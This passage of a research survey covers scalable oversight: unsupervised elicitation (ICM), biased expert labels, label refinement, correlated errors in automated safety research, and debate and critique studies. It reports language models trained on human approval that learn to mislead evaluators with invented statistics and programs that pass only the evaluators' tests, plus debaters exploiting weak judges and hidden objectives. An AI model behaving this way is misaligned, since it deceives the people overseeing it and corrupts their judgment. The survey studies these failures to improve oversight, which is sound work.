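$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}\right)-I(D)$$

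where *P* is the model's own probability for label *y*ᵢ on example *x*ᵢ, *I*(*D*) counts contradictions and α sets the balance between them.

In an example from Wen and colleagues, the model has to label four claims true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on unit tests. Labeling all four true makes the labels predictable but contradictory. Labeling lying and correct code as more harmless avoids contradiction, but no single idea explains both choices. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless makes the labels both predictable and consistent.

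A realistic dataset has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives a few examples, usually eight, random labels and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and chooses the label the model finds most probable, given the labels so far. It can also revisit an earlier example.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two and keeps the best.
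4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, more often early in the search, so that a poor start doesn't trap it.
5. After many repetitions, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

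The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on the ICM labels or on labels from outside, and for CCS.

| Task | ICM | Labels from outside | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

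On the last task, each training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore beat noisy labels from individuals, which is easier than beating labels from careful experts.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used the reward model's scores to train the assistant. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about equal, on average, to one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The assistant trained with ICM labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code.

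They also imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to label the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing, because this preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. ICM can draw out standards that a model has already learned, such as a dislike of clichés, but not preferences particular to one expert. Models may already have learned some of researchers' standards for proposals, since some models' novelty ratings in TASTE matched researchers' preferences moderately well.

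### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are. In these datasets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these properties and tested methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS; a method similar to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into its prompt; and a probe trained on easy statements about which number is larger.

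To make another feature prominent, the researchers used mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had odd punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense, probably because the models give more weight to an authority's opinion than to style.

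The same thing happened with naturally occurring features. One dataset contained political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the answers from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this. On a set of online comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Every method except the relative of ICM, including the combinations that had worked on the political statements, gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

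Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. Training only on incorrect mathematics solutions barely harmed CCS, but training only on correct ones made it much worse. In a more realistic test, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on numbers, which was not trained on those sequences, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

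For questions without an answer, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. If *G* is the set of scores for mathematics and *X* an equal mixture of both kinds, the measure is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose both kinds of score have the same average, and the mathematics scores have a variance of 1. If the opinion scores cluster near the middle with a variance of 0.1, the measure is 91%. If they are spread as widely as the mathematics scores, it is 50%. Every method trained without labels, or with only easy ones, stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a blog post on the same work, adds that the relative of ICM classified every politically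 liberal answer as correct. A judge that learned research taste this way might likewise treat one side of a disagreement about values as fact.

Canavan and colleagues found that averaging many probes and combining CCS with labels from an easy task each helped sometimes. Neither solved these problems as they had hoped, and no method was reliable on the three challenges. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and they concede that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial. Still, a developer without labels wouldn't notice any of these failures.

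### Testing transfer with a few expert labels

When experts judge well but rarely, a developer can train without their labels and use the labels only for testing. Suppose the developer has a judge trained with ICM or on an easier task, and an expert compares 100 random pairs of research plans. The expert prefers the longer plan in 75 pairs, and the judge agrees with the expert 75% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer plan would get the same result, so this agreement rate doesn't show that the judge uses anything besides length.

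The same 100 labels can expose a judge that simply favors longer plans. The expert preferred the shorter plan in 25 of the pairs. A judge that always chose the longer plan would get all 25 wrong, while one that was right 75% of the time regardless of length would get about 19 right. The developer can repeat the check for other features, such as tone or fashionable vocabulary, without new labels, but she will miss any feature she doesn't think to check.

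A developer can test a policy trained on other tasks by having experts compare its outputs with those of the untrained policy, without knowing which is which. Using several levels of difficulty would show how far the improvement extends to harder tasks. Suppose experts prefer the trained policy on 80% of short plans, 70% of longer ones and 60% of complete research projects. With 100 pairs at each level, the difference between 80% and 60% would be too large to attribute to chance. The test would require 600 readings, which would take 100 hours at 10 minutes each, though complete projects would take longer. Since 600 is 8% of the number of labels in Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning run, a developer could reasonably try transfer before paying for the full loop.

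Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of tasks for such experiments. Some are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for a specialist, as in sandwiching. Others come from research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, so the researchers have results that the model was not trained on.

If the improvement shrinks as tasks get harder, the developer should expect little improvement on even harder tasks. If it stays constant, she has some reason for optimism, but transfer could still fail just beyond the hardest task her experts can judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to go further: understanding generalization well enough to predict it, or helping people judge the harder task.

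## When experts cannot tell good outputs from bad

The methods so far mostly treat the expert's verdict as the truth that a proxy should match. When experts share a bias, averaging their verdicts does not remove it, and collecting more labels and improving the proxy will make the proxy reproduce the bias more closely.

### How more labels can make training worse

Suppose a policy writes two research plans. Plan A is sound and has a true merit of 60. Plan B has a true merit of 55 because some of its test data also appears in its training data, which would inflate its results. Each expert's score has random noise with a standard deviation of 12 points. The table shows how often the average score ranks plan A higher, first with noise alone and then when every expert also misses the flaw and gives plan B 10 points too many.

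| Experts scoring each plan | Plan A wins, random error only | Plan A wins, shared bias as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 16 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Averaging the experts' scores would show plan A's true 5-point lead if there were no bias, but with the bias it shows plan B ahead by 5 points. A single expert would pick the better plan fairly often by luck, but the average score from a hundred experts would almost never favor it.

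A judge model that reproduced the experts' average exactly would score the plans 60 and 65, for advantages of −2.5 and +2.5. Replacing the expert reward with true merit in the earlier estimate of a training step's effect gives a change in average merit of η × (60 × −2.5 + 55 × 2.5)/2, or −6.25η, so each step makes the plans worse while the experts' scores rise.

The checks described earlier would not catch this. The advantage correlation would be 1, and prediction-powered inference would return the experts' inflated average. Fresh feedback wouldn't help either, because it would contain the same bias.

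If haste causes the bias, a developer can have experts review a small random sample much more slowly, then use the average difference between the slow and quick scores to correct the overall average of the quick scores. Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score in the same way. This comparison does not reveal mistakes that experts would still make on careful review.

### Policies that learn to mislead people

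Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback produces outputs that fool people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Questions about long passages.** The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage of about 5,000 tokens in front of them.
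- **Programming problems.** Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests of their own.

For the questions, the researchers trained the policy with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses. For the programs, they imitated a hurried reviewer. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

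| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Evaluators judging outputs from the policy trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs as on the original's, so they had not become careless.

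The original policy's bad arguments were often easy to spot. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained policy argued consistently and invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. Its faulty programs could pass all the tests the evaluators wrote, which it had never seen. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The original policy's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

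These models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The benchmark's answers came from three to five people reading without a time limit, so people with enough time could evidently do the task. The experiment shows that policies exploited the evaluators' lack of time, but not that they could fool an expert with ample time. The fault lay in the reward, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often.

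More recent experiments have used stronger models, but instructed them to persuade instead of training them on human approval. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged claims about it before and after talking to an AI consultant that argued for one answer. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant contradicted their initial belief. Such results show that a fluent model can talk people out of correct beliefs, but not how readily a model would learn to do so in training.

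### Correcting the demonstrations instead of the policy

Developers often train a policy to imitate human demonstrations before training it on preferences. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines what happens when both the demonstrations and the preferences are unreliable. In most of the experiments, a small language model supplied both, and a larger one learned from them.

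As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the larger model outperformed its supervisor but copied some of its mistakes. Further DPO training on the small model's preferences brought little or no improvement. A weak KL penalty let the larger model over-optimize against the bad preferences, while a strong one kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes.

Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the preferences to repair the demonstrations:

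1. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it did not see, so it can't simply repeat answers it has memorized.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. If the supervisor prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration. At most 15% of the set changes in each round, starting with the supervisor's most confident choices.
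5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the revised set, and the process repeats.

Restarting from scratch lets the model change a great deal without building on an earlier model's mistakes. An example that ignores the 15% limit shows how much supervisor error the method can tolerate. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations are correct, and the models' new answers are correct half the time, whether or not the demonstration is. Then only the new answer is correct in 30% of pairs, and only the demonstration is correct in 20%. A supervisor who picks the correct answer in 70% of these pairs repairs 21% of the set and spoils 6%, raising the share of correct demonstrations to 55%. One who picks it 30% of the time repairs 9% and spoils 14%, lowering the share to 35%.

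Refinement beat DPO in all four settings where a small model was the supervisor. These settings covered school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The gains were modest, at most about 8 percentage points over six rounds. Accepting new answers without comparison made the model worse, so even poor preferences were useful.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people working quickly, who spent one or two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute on each comparison. One worker, asked to explain random forests, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker accepted a model's correct explanation in its place. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO did.

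However, the results suggested that people compared these answers fairly well even when rushed. The human study therefore supports refinement when demonstrations are poor but comparisons are decent. If a shared bias makes experts prefer the wrong answer most of the time, refinement will add that bias to the training data. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, so the result may not extend to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

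### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues think that developers will face systematic error when they use AI agents to study whether more advanced AI systems are safe. Their argument does not assume that the agents sabotage the work. It runs as follows:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors collect where reviewers miss them.
2. AI agents make mistakes unlike those people make, so reviewers don't know what to look for.
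3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to be wrong together, so ten agreeing results may be worth little more than one.
4. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. A wrong safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

One paper concludes that automated research could pass extensive human review and make a system look safe, yet still be badly wrong. It adds that agents will produce more work than people can read closely, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

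One example of correlated error is a set of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system has no hidden objective, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the probability of a hidden objective is 20% before anyone reads the papers, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system has no hidden objective as if it has one. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, and ten reduce them to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.024%.

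Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that if it is, a system with a hidden objective would pass every test as easily as one without. With *n* papers and a probability *f* that the shared theory is false, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1-f}{2^n}+f\right)$$

For ten papers this gives a probability of about 2.5%, a hundred times the first figure. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%.

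Nobody would find the problem by reviewing the papers one at a time. After a single paper, the probability is 11% if the reader trusts the theory completely and 12% if she allows for the chance that it is false. Each paper could be correct on its own, and the difference matters only when someone combines them.

### Testing the argument

Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that errors become concentrated where reviewers miss them. Their evaluators often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained policy's faulty programs contained fewer such errors. But a researcher's results usually get more than one quick reading. Other people try to build on them, which often exposes false results.

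The claim about unfamiliar mistakes has less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system under examination that it was being tested. A human researcher would probably not do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. However, some strange mistakes are obvious, such as an argument that changes sides halfway through. Training on approval tends to remove obvious mistakes, so the dangerous ones are those that look normal.

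Differences between human and machine errors can also be useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, found that an AI checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. This worked because people and the AI tended to struggle with different sentences.

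Panels of AI judges provide evidence that similar models make the same mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave some members of each panel a false belief and had the panel discuss a question, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. On panels of seven judges, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% when all the judges were the same model, and raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed several models. On the same-model panels, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one.

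The mixed panels also included stronger models and judges with different assigned personalities, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Mixing models also has limits, since Rentschler and Roberts' policy learned wording that fooled most of four different evaluators. Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence. It is plausible that AI research would be more correlated than human research, but these experiments do not measure this.

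### Critiques, debate and decomposition

Instead of accepting flawed verdicts, developers can try to help people reach better ones. Three techniques rely on the idea that checking a specific point is easier than judging the whole output:

- **Critique.** A model points out possible faults. An expert who would not have noticed that a plan's test data also appears in its training data may be able to confirm it in a minute once someone tells her where to look.
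- **Debate.** Each of the two opposing models has a reason to expose the other's errors to the human judge, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.
- **Decomposition.** A model breaks a hard question into smaller ones, people or other models answer those, and someone combines the answers.

A critic that raises too many false alarms would waste the expert's time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured the false-alarm rate on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false, excluding two reviewers built on open-weight models. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Asking for criticisms in a fixed structure sometimes raised the rate without producing more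 false alarms. GPT-5.5's rate on the machine-learning papers rose from 9% (12 of 131 criticisms) to 13% (9 of 69) because the structure mostly removed general comments, which are rarely wrong.

An expert needs a critic that rarely raises false alarms and also catches flaws she would miss. If both of them miss the same flaw, she will be more confident in the output because the critic reported no problem.

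### Experiments with human judges

Jain and colleagues also compared nine ways of showing people the AI fact-checker's work. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time.

Showing people the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdicts, was the only kind of help that clearly raised their accuracy, to 73.3%. Their accuracy rose on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. People who saw the AI's full analysis were the most accurate when the AI was right, at 86%, but were less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also deals with how to help people who can consult an AI that is usually but not always right.

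The experiment also included a simple debate, with one analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate did not make people more or less accurate, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it. Each side argued only once, on sentences where the AI's confidence was already low, so longer debates on other questions could do better.

The best combination, which was right 91.3% of the time, used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence elsewhere. But when the same pool of people had more practice, they became more accurate without assistance, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full analysis with the AI's confidence now made them less accurate.

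Carro and colleagues tested debate more fully, with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. After questioning a single AI that argued for one side, they chose it 48.8% of the time, down slightly from 51.3%.

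The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. It would have risen to 50% if people had only come to doubt their false beliefs and guessed. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 92 people, which is too small to reliably distinguish 57.6% from 50%. The result was stronger when several people's answers were combined and weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate brought no further improvement.

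Debate was less dependable with AI judges, which would have to give most of the verdicts in training. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Neither study trained a policy on the judges' decisions, so neither shows whether these methods would still work under optimization. A policy rewarded for winning debates could learn which arguments persuade people, just as Wen and colleagues' policy learned which programs pass their tests. Carro and colleagues mention two projects from 2026 that did train with debate. One improved mathematical accuracy, though the debaters also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. The other reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

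### Why smaller questions may still be hard

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions would remove the difficult judgements. One of those questions might be how much developers can learn about the system they want to deploy from an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model. Experts could disagree about that just as they disagree about the full assessment. Splitting the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of safety research.

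Combining the answers is also hard. Debate suits a chain of deductions, where a judge can reject the conclusion after finding one false step. In the example of the ten papers, the combined answer can be wrong without any false step. A good debater could usefully point out that all ten depend on one theory, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely that theory is to be wrong, and no experiment in the papers can supply this probability. Changing her estimate from 10% to 1% lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 2.5% to 0.27%.

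Bowkis and colleagues suggest two directions for research. Assessors could use *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Alternatively, an agent could replace a large body of papers with a few new ones that capture their findings. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and its score would measure how much the new papers had kept. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer dependencies to trace, but a false theory behind the original papers could carry over into the new ones.

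### Judging the process as well as the output

An expert who can't judge an output may still be able to judge how it was produced. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the first kind of judgment output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. A reader who can't check a string-theory textbook can ask who wrote it and whether they are competent and trying to be accurate. People often rely on this kind of evidence about colleagues, but they have less of it about AI systems, so they need to judge AI outputs more carefully.

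To learn how an AI produces its outputs, developers can study its behaviour on tasks they can check, then try to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. They can also examine its activations for signs of deception, but this may not detect errors that no one meant to teach the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own model's misleading programs.

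Carlsmith is nevertheless more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, because he thinks much safety research is easier to judge than they suggest. He divides research into three kinds. The first aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. The second resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with more experiments. The third is conceptual, such as choosing an overall safety strategy, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. People have a good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker one of judging conceptual questions.

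He proposes automating the measurable and experimental work before the conceptual work. AI agents could run many experiments on debate, on methods for reading a model's internal workings, and on how training generalizes. Better evaluation tools would then help people judge the conceptual research. The agents would only need to match the best human researchers, so people would not have to judge superhuman work at this stage. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as medicine and software.

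Chen and colleagues' agents found ways to reduce ten measured failures in small models, which suggests that the measurable part of the work is already feasible for agents. But people chose those failures and checked that the benchmarks measured them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine-looking work involves many such choices, including which behaviours to test for and how to interpret a result. Carlsmith responds that physicists and biologists make similar choices and still make progress. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that progress to scientists having the chance to be wrong and try again.

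Carlsmith accepts that combining experimental results into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of this work themselves, without major new theories, when assessing the first AI systems that can match top safety researchers. If they can't, they would need AI help with the questions whose answers they are worst at judging.
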